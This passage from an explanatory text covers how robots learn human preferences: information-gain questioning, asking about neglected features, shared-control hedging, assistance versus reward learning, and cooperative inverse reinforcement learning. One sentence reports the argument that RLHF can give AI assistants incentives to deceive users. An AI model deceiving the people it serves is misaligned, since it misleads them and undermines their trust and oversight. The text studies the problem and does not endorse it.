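The calculation depends on how accurate the robot's model of the person is, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. At β = 1, a 60/40 split means that the two paths differ in reward by about 0.4. A robot that wrongly set β to 5 would predict an 88/12 split and estimate that the question would yield 0.47 bits of information instead of 0.03, so it would go back to asking hard questions.

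Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into baskets and reaching around obstacles. They generated 100 random reward functions and simulated people's answers. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks and fewer wrong answers from the simulated people, especially early on. Letting the simulated people answer "about equal" helped volume removal, partly because a pair of identical options no longer got the top score, but information gain still did better.

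They then tested the rules on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the final behaviour of the robot that had learned from those questions (p < 0.05). Before answering, participants ranked the features of the task to encourage them to be consistent. People who haven't thought about what they want might therefore answer less reliably under either rule.

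Both rules are greedy, meaning that the robot picks the best next question without considering the ones after it. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in general. But Bıyık and colleagues prove that a greedy robot can still get at least 95% as much information as the best sequence would provide, if it asks about three times as many questions. The proof assumes that the robot chooses from a finite list of questions, and it ignores sampling errors.

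### When to stop asking

People get tired of answering questions, so Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty for asking it. They prove that the robot should stop when even the best question has a negative score. The proof relies on diminishing returns, which means that later questions can't, on average, be worth more than the best one available now.

In the mug example, suppose the robot asks a question only when the expected information gain is more than 0.1 bits. The 90/10 question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits the first time, so the robot asks it. Asking again has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, so the robot repeats the question. If both answers agree, the robot is 99% sure of what the person wants, and it stops because asking a third time would add only 0.03 bits. If they disagree, it is back at even odds and should ask again.

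The designer still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time. The score also values every bit of information about θ equally, even when the answer would not change what the robot does.

### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

A robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask for a comparison or another kind of feedback, such as a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight simulated gridworlds of 25 by 25 squares, using four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the colour of each square, with unknown weights for red, green and blue. The robot made ten requests, each for either a demonstration between a given start and goal or a comparison of two paths. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

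Demonstrations were the best request early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later. A robot that could ask for both ended up with lower regret than one that could only ask for demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer requests than one that could only ask for comparisons. This makes sense because a demonstration is evidence that one path is better than all the others. After a few demonstrations, the remaining reward functions presumably agree about the best path and differ only in how they rank the rest, which a comparison can test.

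The simulated people in this experiment never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations, since these are harder to give than a choice between two paths. Jeon and colleagues also counted each demonstration as a single request, though it would take a real person more effort. (They used a form of volume removal, but with error-free answers, a pair of identical paths rules out nothing and so would have scored badly.) Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had already built a robot that follows the same order, using demonstrations to form a rough initial belief and then comparisons to refine it. In their numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than a standard method using only comparisons.

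A robot can also learn faster by getting more information from each question. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) has the robot ask both which option the person prefers and which feature was responsible for that preference. In the mug example, someone who prefers the low and slow path could add that the height was what mattered.

*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) reviews this work and reports that choosing questions by information gain is ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods such as volume removal, though it does not tie the figure to a particular task. Much of the more recent work moves away from comparisons, because a person has to watch two trajectories to give at most one bit of information. When people instead commented in ordinary language on a single trajectory, the robot learned almost twice as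 fast in clock time. Their choice of which aspect of the behaviour to mention is also a clue to what they care about.

Some systems in the overview let people teach a robot without operating it. With HAND, a person does the task with their own hand in front of a camera, and the robot searches its stored movements for similar ones and practises those. These recordings were about five times faster to collect than demonstrations given by remote control, and a real arm learned long tasks from a single recording in under four minutes. With ReWiND, the person only describes the task in words, and a reward model trained on videos scores the robot's progress. An hour of practice made a real two-armed robot's existing policies five times better. HAND is an impressive way to teach skills, but it imitates behaviour and doesn't infer a reward, so the robot learns how to put a capsule in a coffee machine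 without learning what the person wanted from it.

### Asking about what the person didn't show

Information gain helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and their demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. An ordinary IRL robot will become quite confident that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

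Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · Φᵢ(ξ))

For each feature i, the formula contains only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) will therefore give the same demonstrations as someone who cares but wasn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0). The robot can't tell the two apart by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

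Their method looks for features that the person may have neglected, and then asks about them:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. People keep a feature fairly steady when they are attending to it.
3. It compares this variation with simulations in which it knows whether the demonstrator was attending to the feature, and works out which features the person probably neglected.
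4. It names those features, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.
5. It learns from both sets, giving the old demonstrations little weight on the named feature and the new ones little weight on everything else.

Step 1 makes the robot depend on a language model's estimate of what people usually want. In one simulation, the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all of which the researchers defined as irrelevant. If someone minded the cup passing over their apple, the robot would probably never ask about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask people whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

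In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. Asking about the features it had detected worked better than asking about random ones, though with two neglected features the advantage depended on which two. When the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

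Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. The robot requested demonstrations in three ways: without an explanation, after performing the path it currently estimated to be best, or by naming the feature it was uncertain about. Participants knew all four objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature, so this study tested the explanations and not the detection.

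| Request | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| Robot performs its current best path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the improvement was only about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories. It also depended on the weighting in step 5. Without that weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the explanation seems to help mainly because the robot knows what the person is attending to and can interpret their demonstrations accordingly. The demonstrations also changed somewhat, since people became less careful about the features the robot hadn't named.

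Participants didn't report less work with the explanations. Five liked them best, five preferred to see the robot's current path, and two preferred no explanation. One who preferred the path said making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" was easier than teaching from an abstract description.

### Showing the person what the robot has learned

A person also learns something about the robot from an explanation such as "I'm unsure about the laptop", and this affects the feedback they give next. Bıyık's overview describes an intervention model in which people compare what they would do with what they *expect* the robot to do, and step in if the difference is worth the effort. If they wrongly expect the arm to steer around the laptop, they will do nothing, and the robot may take their inaction as approval of a path straight over the laptop.

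One remedy is for the robot to demonstrate its objective. In work that Merker and colleagues cite, Huang and colleagues (2019) have robots choose behaviours that help people understand what the robot is optimising. This reverses the roles in IRL, because the person now has to infer the robot's reward from examples.

Some examples show what a robot has learned much better than others. For instance, a person may want to know whether a robot arm has learned to avoid laptops. On an empty table, the arm takes the same path either way. If a laptop lies on the shortest route, the arm passes over it unless it has learned to go around. To find such cases, a robot can work out how it would behave under its own objective and under alternative ones, then show the person a situation where the behaviours differ.

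Merker and colleagues' study suggests that behaviour alone can be hard to interpret. When participants watched the arm perform its current best path, they often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. However, the robot hadn't chosen those paths to be informative, so the study didn't test Huang and colleagues' approach.

### Learning in both directions

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied communication in both directions between people and robots. They built an online game in which a human commander leads three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to find a safe path to the opposite corner while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The researchers gave each commander percentages showing how much each goal mattered.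 The scouts started with equal percentages and had to work out the commander's.

In each round, every scout proposes a move and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts update their estimate of the commander's values by assuming that accepted proposals fit those values better than rejected ones, and that the commander chooses replies partly to teach them. After a rejection, the scout makes a new plan from the updated estimate and carries it out without seeking approval again, so the commander can't steer it simply by rejecting proposals.

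The 135 participants were randomly split into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason, such as that a path was among the best for saving time. The third group got a fuller explanation as well, including what the move would sacrifice and how the scouts currently weighted the goals. The scouts used the same learning method and policy in all three groups, so if they learned more in one group, it had to be because the explanations led people to give more useful replies.

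Yuan and colleagues measured alignment with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs of goals are in the right order.

| | Proposals only | Short reason | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimate and the commander's values (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
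| Did commanders get better at judging the scouts' estimate? | No (p = 0.776) | Yes (p = 0.002) | Yes (p = 0.007) |

The scouts learned in every group, but they learned more when they explained themselves, and this gap appeared by a quarter of the way through the game. Short and full explanations didn't differ significantly in how much they helped the scouts, but commanders judged the scouts' estimate more accurately with full explanations than with short ones throughout the second half of the game. Commanders who saw only proposals didn't get any better at telling what the scouts had learned, even though they had just as many chances to watch them.

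People in the full-explanation group understood the scouts better but didn't teach them noticeably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may already have taken up most of people's attention, or that the replies may have been too crude for the extra understanding to help. Each round has three proposals to accept or reject, so only eight replies are possible, and someone with a rough idea of the scouts' values may be able to find the best one.

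The study shows that explanations can improve what a robot learns from the same kind of feedback, but the setting made the problem easier because participants could see their values on the screen as four percentages. Most people couldn't say what percentage of their values concerns keeping a mug low. The researchers also left the effect of alignment on performance in the game for future work. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) have since moved closer to ordinary life in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, with a benchmark of household activities in which a robot has to respect both a person's preferences and the physical limits of the task.

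The explanations also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the scouts. This may be because the scouts always reached the far corner, whatever they had learned about the commander's values.

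## Helping while the person's goal is still uncertain

A robot can't do much else while it stops to ask a question. People also reveal a lot about what they want just by working on a task, so a robot can often start helping early and refine its guess about the goal as it goes. The simplest way to model this is to treat the person as part of the robot's environment, acting by a fixed rule that depends on a goal the robot can't see.

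### The hidden-goal model

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal g from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant can use its turn to do nothing. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not g. It tries to maximise the total reward, judged from the person's point of view. The goal g is a simple kind of θ, with a short list of possible values.

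The person's rule is a policy π(a | s, g), the probability that they take action a in state s when their goal is g. The policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one. After each action the assistant updates its belief about g with Bayes' rule, as the kitchen robot did. Fern and colleagues start from a Boltzmann policy and treat it as a set of imaginary observations, which the person's real actions gradually outweigh. The assistant can therefore help a new user straight away and learn their habits later.

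In the worst case, this problem is not much easier than an ordinary POMDP, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes during an episode. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even if the outcome of every assistant action is certain, which almost certainly rules out an efficient general method. However, their proof uses a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, while someone clicking through folders usually reveals their goal much sooner.

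They also prove a more encouraging result for help that the person can ignore without losing anything, such as a suggested shortcut to a folder. Suppose the person accepts every suggestion that suits their goal, and the assistant always makes the suggestion most likely to suit the goals not yet ruled out. Each rejection then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant can make at most ten wrong suggestions.

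Twelve graduate students tried a version of this in a game on a grid of 49 squares. They had to fetch a resource such as wood or gold, opening a door each time they left a square, and the assistant tried to open the right door before they did. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions that an optimal player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Even that assistant couldn't save every action, because the player always opened the first door. Participants liked that the system tolerated roundabout routes.

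Later systems differ in what the assistant doesn't know about the person and in how it can help. In *NOPA* (2023), a household helper carries out only the first step of its plan, then looks at the person's latest actions and plans again. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives advice while uncertain about both the person's reward and their biases. Fern and colleagues relied on the assistant's designer to list the possible goals, and had no method for learning a goal missing from the list.

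### Sharing control of a robot arm

A wrong guess does no harm in the door game, because the player can open another door, but a robot arm that guesses wrong moves the person's cup further away.

People who steer a robot arm with a joystick need help because the arm can move in more ways than the joystick can. Commonly, the robot predicts which object the person is after and, once confident enough, blends its own movements with theirs. On a crowded table, it may not be confident until the hand has nearly reached the object. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a system of this kind on an arm that fed people. The system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start.

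Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had already proposed helping with all the likely goals at once. They treat the task as a POMDP whose observations are joystick inputs. An input that would move the hand efficiently towards the cup raises the robot's belief that the cup is the goal, by the Boltzmann rule with costs in place of rewards. The robot must ignore where the hand went, because the robot is moving the hand too. Otherwise it might nudge the hand towards the cup, take the movement as evidence that the person wants the cup, and nudge harder.

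To choose its own action, the robot averages over the goals:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(a)

Here b(g) is the probability the robot assigns to goal g, and Q_g(a) is the value of action a if the goal is g and the robot acts optimally for g afterwards. Suppose the robot assigns 0.6 to a cup and 0.4 to a bowl, which are side by side some distance ahead of the hand.

| Movement | Worth if the person wants the cup | Worth if they want the bowl | Expected worth |
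|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cup | 10 | 2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| Towards the bowl | 2 | 10 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Straight ahead | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that commits to the likelier goal scores 6.8. One that hedges by going straight ahead scores 8, even though that isn't the best move for either goal. A robot that waits until it is 90% sure of the goal doesn't help yet.

If p is the belief in the cup, moving towards the cup has an expected value of 2 + 8p, so the robot should turn that way once p is above 0.75. Suppose the person now pushes the joystick in a way that has probability 0.73 if they want the cup and 0.27 if they want the bowl. The belief in the cup rises from 0.6 to 0.80, turning towards it is worth 8.4, and the robot turns. The robot can't always hedge. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, and the robot helps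 more as it becomes more confident in one of them.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this rule with a robot that picks one goal at random, weighted by its belief, and pursues it. In a puzzle with doors and keys, the quickest plan for the likeliest goal could make another goal unreachable. The averaging robot kept both likely goals reachable, while the robot that chose at random was less safe. But in the one puzzle where the robot's inferences were inaccurate, averaging failed and choosing at random sometimes helped.

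### What people thought of the help

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell compared their hedging robot with one that used predicting and blending. Both systems predicted the goal in the same way. Ten participants, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. They finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021) with the hedging robot.

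Participants didn't like the hedging robot more. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated it 4.1 out of 7 and the blending robot 4.9. On a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending and 7 meant hedging, the average was 2.9. Neither difference was significant with only ten people, but the researchers had expected people to prefer hedging because earlier studies had linked speed with satisfaction. One participant who got faster with practice complained, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own."

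Participants also used the hedging robot in different ways. Some who liked it let it do most of the moving and touched the joystick only to steer it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. The robot's model accounts for neither reaction because it assumes that people steer as though they had no help. If someone adapts to the robot, the meaning of a small push changes. A person may even plan around what the robot will learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's update then depends on the person's whole policy.

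The task also seems to matter. In the later feeding study, people had to line up a fork with a bite of food, which is harder than grasping a cup. They were again faster with the hedging robot, and this time they preferred it. They said it helped most at the start, when it turned the fork and moved towards all the bites, because that was the slowest part to do by hand. People may accept less control when the work is tedious enough, though this study doesn't establish a general rule.

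In a third study, a robot stamped boxes while a person wrapped others. With the hedging robot, people spent less time idle and in collision, but total times were mixed because a robot that commits to one goal can use a better motion planner once it is confident.

Another way to leave people in charge is to limit how far the robot departs from their input. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the robot considers the actions it rates as good enough and takes the one closest to the user's input, even if it rates another action higher. The user can adjust what counts as good enough.

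### A shortcut that never asks

Averaging the values for each goal is a shortcut called QMDP, or hindsight optimisation. It assumes that all uncertainty will end after one step. In the table, going straight ahead is worth 8 only if the robot knows the goal after its first move. If it is still unsure, it may turn the wrong way, so the true value is lower. Provided the robot's model is right, QMDP can overestimate an action's value but never underestimates it.

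The robot can solve the problem quickly by working out the best behaviour for each goal separately, as if it knew the goal, and then taking an average. The robot arm in Javdani and his co-authors' work can do this 50 times a second. The arm that learned from pushes used the same simplification.

QMDP's drawback is that it assigns no value to information. Suppose the hand has gone as far forward as is useful and now has to turn towards the cup or the bowl, with the belief still at 0.6 and 0.4. The robot can also wait a moment, with a penalty of 0.5, or ask the person which one they want, with a penalty of 1.

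| Action | Worth according to QMDP | Actual worth if the person gives no further input |
|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the cup | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Wait | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | At most 8.5 |
| Ask | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |

A robot using QMDP waits, because QMDP assumes the goal will be known a moment later anyway. That assumption may be about right if the person is still steering. But if they have let go of the joystick to see what the robot does, the robot's belief about the goal stays the same, so it repeats the calculation and waits again. It could do this indefinitely, losing 0.5 each time. QMDP also gives the robot no reason to ask about the goal, because it treats a question as waiting with a larger loss.

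Fern and colleagues observe that their assistant, too, often does nothing when the goal is very unclear. They partly correct for this by searching a few steps ahead before applying the shortcut. With simulated users in the door game, searching three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62% but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

Javdani and colleagues argue that QMDP suits shared control because a person with a joystick gives input continually, so the robot learns the goal without acting to gather information. In the later paper, they add that a robot seeking information would move the hand to wherever the person's next input would be most revealing, which could frustrate someone trying to get a drink. This is a good defence of QMDP for joystick control, but a weaker one for a household robot whose owner is away and gives it little input.

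### Learning first, or learning while helping

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), considers such a robot and contrasts two designs, assistance and reward learning. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and a second module optimises the result. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, warns that the second step can amplify even small mistakes from the first in unpredictable ways.

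In assistance, a single policy does both jobs. The robot's objective is the person's reward under the true θ, as in the fix for the coffee robot. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained that assistance is also a POMDP in which θ is hidden. The robot learns about θ when it expects that to help, rather than as a separate aim.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at work and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling, and finish the pie.

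Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, and the right pie is worth 10 points and a wrong one 4. The crust takes an hour, and the filling and baking take another. Each hour that Alice has to wait at home subtracts 1 point.

| Plan | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and have the pie ready | (10 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 6 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then finish the pie | 10 − 1 = 9 |

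A reward-learning robot can follow either of the first two plans, depending on whether it finishes learning before or after Alice comes home. It can't follow the third, because that plan requires the robot to start work while expecting to learn more later. QMDP would follow part of the third plan by making the crust, which helps with every pie, but it wouldn't ask about the filling if asking carried any larger penalty than waiting.

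Shah and his co-authors argue that an often-suggested fix, alternating ten steps of learning with ten steps of acting, doesn't work because the two modules still don't communicate. The acting module does what is best under the current belief, without allowing for what Alice might say later, so it may well start filling the pie with apples.

Assistance also affects which questions the robot asks. In the interview, Shah imagines a new household robot that asks when its owner likes to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions are relevant to θ, so a robot whose only objective is to learn θ has no reason to skip the last one. An assistance robot values an answer by how much it would improve the robot's later actions. It doesn't ask about the aliens because it doesn't expect them to arrive, and it can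 ask later if that changes. It doesn't need to identify θ in full and may never do so.

The robot can also learn without asking anything. In another of Shah's examples, it starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is almost certainly welcome. Meanwhile the person begins collecting ingredients for a pie, so the robot fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward-learning robot could watch someone bake from start to finish and help the next time, but it couldn't use what it saw to help with the same pie.

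Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, in which the robot communicates first and acts afterwards. An optimal assistance robot therefore can't do worse than a reward-learning robot with the same model of the person, as long as that model is correct. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, adds that designers don't have to program in useful behaviour, because it emerges from solving the assistance problem. For example, the pie robot doesn't have to be told to start with the crust.

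### What assistance costs

Shah concedes in the interview that optimal assistance takes a lot of computation. The robot has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have, update all of them as she acts, and plan for what it might learn later, which is intractable when the list of reward functions is long. The paper compares ideal agents and leaves open how to build one, so the pie example shows only what an optimal robot would do. Five years later, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had still explored this kind of assistance only in simple settings.

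Laidlaw and his co-authors present assistance as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI assistants using people's judgements of the assistants' behaviour. They argue that RLHF can give an assistant incentives to deceive its users. Shah instead treats human feedback as a way of training a system, and assistance and reward learning as descriptions of what the system does once it is running. Developers could therefore use human feedback to train a system that makes the crust and then asks about the filling.

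Reward learning does have one practical advantage. It produces an explicit reward function, which Carroll notes is easier to interpret than a black-box policy. In principle, Alice could check the robot's estimate of what she wants before it starts baking. If a single neural network both learns and acts, she may be able to check only the finished pie.

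## The human and the robot as players in one game

The robot that bakes the pie treats Alice as part of the environment. It assumes that she comes home and answers questions according to a fixed rule, and it plans around that rule. But if Alice knows that the robot is trying to learn what she wants, she might leave the blueberries on the counter before she goes to work. A fixed rule could include this habit, but it couldn't explain why she has it or predict how she would behave with a different robot.

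Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the human a second player. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and researchers now usually call games of this kind assistance games. (In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of an assistance game. Harder cases have several people, or preferences that change.)

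### What the game consists of

The game has eight components:

| Symbol | Meaning | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is on the counter and the stove |
| A^H | The human's actions | Reach for the grinder, reach for the kettle, wait |
| A^R | The robot's actions | The same, or get a cup |
| T(s′ \| s, a^H, a^R) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The grinder usually works, but sometimes jams |
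| Θ | The possible reward parameters | Coffee, tea |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward, which both players share | 10 for the right drink, −1 for each round it takes |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and θ | A clear counter, with coffee and tea equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much less a later reward counts |

Before play starts, chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know P₀. Each round then goes as follows:

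1. Both players see the current state.
2. Each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. Chance draws the next state from T.

Suppose the human wants coffee. In the first round they reach for the grinder. The robot has no evidence yet, so it gets a cup, which either drink will need. Nobody has a drink at this point, so the shared reward is −1. But the robot has now seen the human reach for the grinder, and if it uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, its belief in coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.73. In the next round it can act on that. (Some versions, including the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first, so that the robot can respond within the same round.)

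The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward counts towards its objective. In the definition, the robot's policy can depend on past states and actions, but not on past rewards. If the robot could observe past rewards, it could often work out θ from them and would have much less need to watch the human. The human's policy can depend on the same history and also on θ.

The value of a pair of policies, one for each player, is the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over P₀. An optimal pair is one with the highest value. Because the players share the same reward, both rank policy pairs the same way.

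The definition also assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows it from the start. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the second assumption seems "perhaps fishy". If θ represents what someone feels like having today, they probably know it, but it will be different tomorrow. If it represents what would be good for them overall, it may stay the same, but they may not know it, and their behaviour may reveal little about it. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell also discusses a later model in which the person has to learn θ from experience.

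### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because both can raise the rewards they later share, even though neither is rewarded directly. The value of a human's action is its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow, which depend partly on what the robot does next. If an action leaves the robot with a more accurate belief, the robot will probably act better later, and the human benefits. So the human may choose a slightly worse action now if the robot can learn more from it. The robot has the same reason to ask questions, as the pie robot did.

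Both reasons disappear when the information has no use. A human has no reason to teach a robot on its last day of service, or to teach it about their taste in music if it can only wash dishes. In research on optimal teaching, the objective is efficient learning, but in this game the players stop teaching and learning once the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

Economists study a related problem, in which an employer must design pay so that an employee will act in the employer's interest. This problem arises because employees have desires of their own. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, and it can act against the human's interests only because it doesn't know θ. A bonus scheme therefore wouldn't help, but a good demonstration might, because it can give the robot information about θ.

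Models that fix the human's policy in advance, such as Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, are special cases of this game. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. The robot can still learn, but the human can't decide to teach it.

### One planner for two players

Games in which players know different things are usually very hard to solve. Each player may need beliefs about what the other has seen and what the other believes. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and the known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier because it has only one piece of private information, θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes.

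A construction from control theory adds a coordinator that sees the state and both players' actions, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action, such as "get a cup". It can't choose the human's action without knowing θ, so it gives the human a rule with an action for each possible θ, such as "use the grinder if you want coffee and the kettle if you want tea". The human knows θ and follows the rule. The coordinator sees the resulting action and, because it knows the rule, can update its belief about θ.

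The coordinator is a single agent that can't see part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. The full state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| full states. A kitchen with 200 states and two drinks has 400 full states.

Replacing two players with one coordinator loses nothing. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies. It can copy the robot's policy directly, because that depends only on what everyone can see, and it can turn the human's policy into a rule by listing what the human would do for each θ. In the other direction, the players can reproduce any coordinator. Each runs the coordinator's calculations privately, and they always agree because they have seen the same things. (The problem remains hard in practice, partly because the coordinator has to choose among a great many possible rules.)

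The reduction also shows what the robot has to remember. An agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief. The coordinator can see s, so its belief concerns only θ and is the same as the robot's belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ. If the robot is 73% sure that the human wants coffee, it doesn't need to remember whether it became that sure after one reach for the grinder or after a long conversation.

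The human's policy is the more demanding of the pair because it depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state and θ. The human has seen everything the robot has, so they can in principle work out what it believes, but this is hard to do while making breakfast. The accuracy of the robot's belief also depends on how well it knows the human's rule. After the same reach for the grinder, a robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule is 73% sure the human wants coffee, while a robot that knows the human is following the coordinator's rule is certain.

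### Acting alone on an average

To connect the game to ordinary IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a version with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and gets no further evidence about θ.

In deployment, Ramachandran and Amir's result applies, so the robot should act as though θ were equal to the mean of its belief. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the proof takes one line:

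average over θ of θ · Φ(ξ) = (average θ) · Φ(ξ)

The robot can't change its belief during deployment, so it should choose the trajectory ξ for which the right-hand side is largest.

In their example, a person values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the person cares only about staples, and at θ = 1 only about paperclips. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. If m is the mean of the robot's belief about θ, the expected worth is 90m for 90 paperclips and 90(1 − m) for 90 staples. The robot should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

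Only the mean of the robot's belief about θ affects what it does here. A robot that is sure θ is 0.5 and a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 will both make 50 of each. The second robot could expect a reward of 90 instead of 50 if it could find out which value was true, but in deployment it has nobody to ask.

### Why an expert demonstration isn't the best one

A best response is the policy that gets the most reward, given the other player's policy. Suppose that in the learning phase the human does what is best on their own turn, as if there were no robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert. The robot's best response is to update its belief with IRL, then maximise the reward for the mean θ. But if the robot uses IRL, does the human have any reason to keep behaving this way?

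In the office-supply game, the human goes first and can make two paperclips (2,0), one paperclip and one staple (1,1), or two staples (0,2). The robot watches, makes its own batch, and the game ends. Initially the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

On their own, the three options are worth 2(1 − θ), 1 and 2θ to the human. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 the options are tied, and we assume the expert makes one of each.

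The robot's best response follows from this. If it sees (0,2), it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees (2,0), it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees (1,1), it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

A human who knows how the robot will respond is choosing among totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, or 51 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49.

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot makes | Worth later | Total |
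|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1.02 | (0,90) | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | 1.00 | (50,50) | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| (2,0) | 0.98 | (90,0) | 44.10 | 45.08 |

An expert would choose (0,2), because 1.02 is the largest number in the second column. By choosing (1,1) instead, the human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) gives the same comparison in dollars, $51.00 against $46.92.

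The human should make one of each whenever 51 is more than either of the other totals:

51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446

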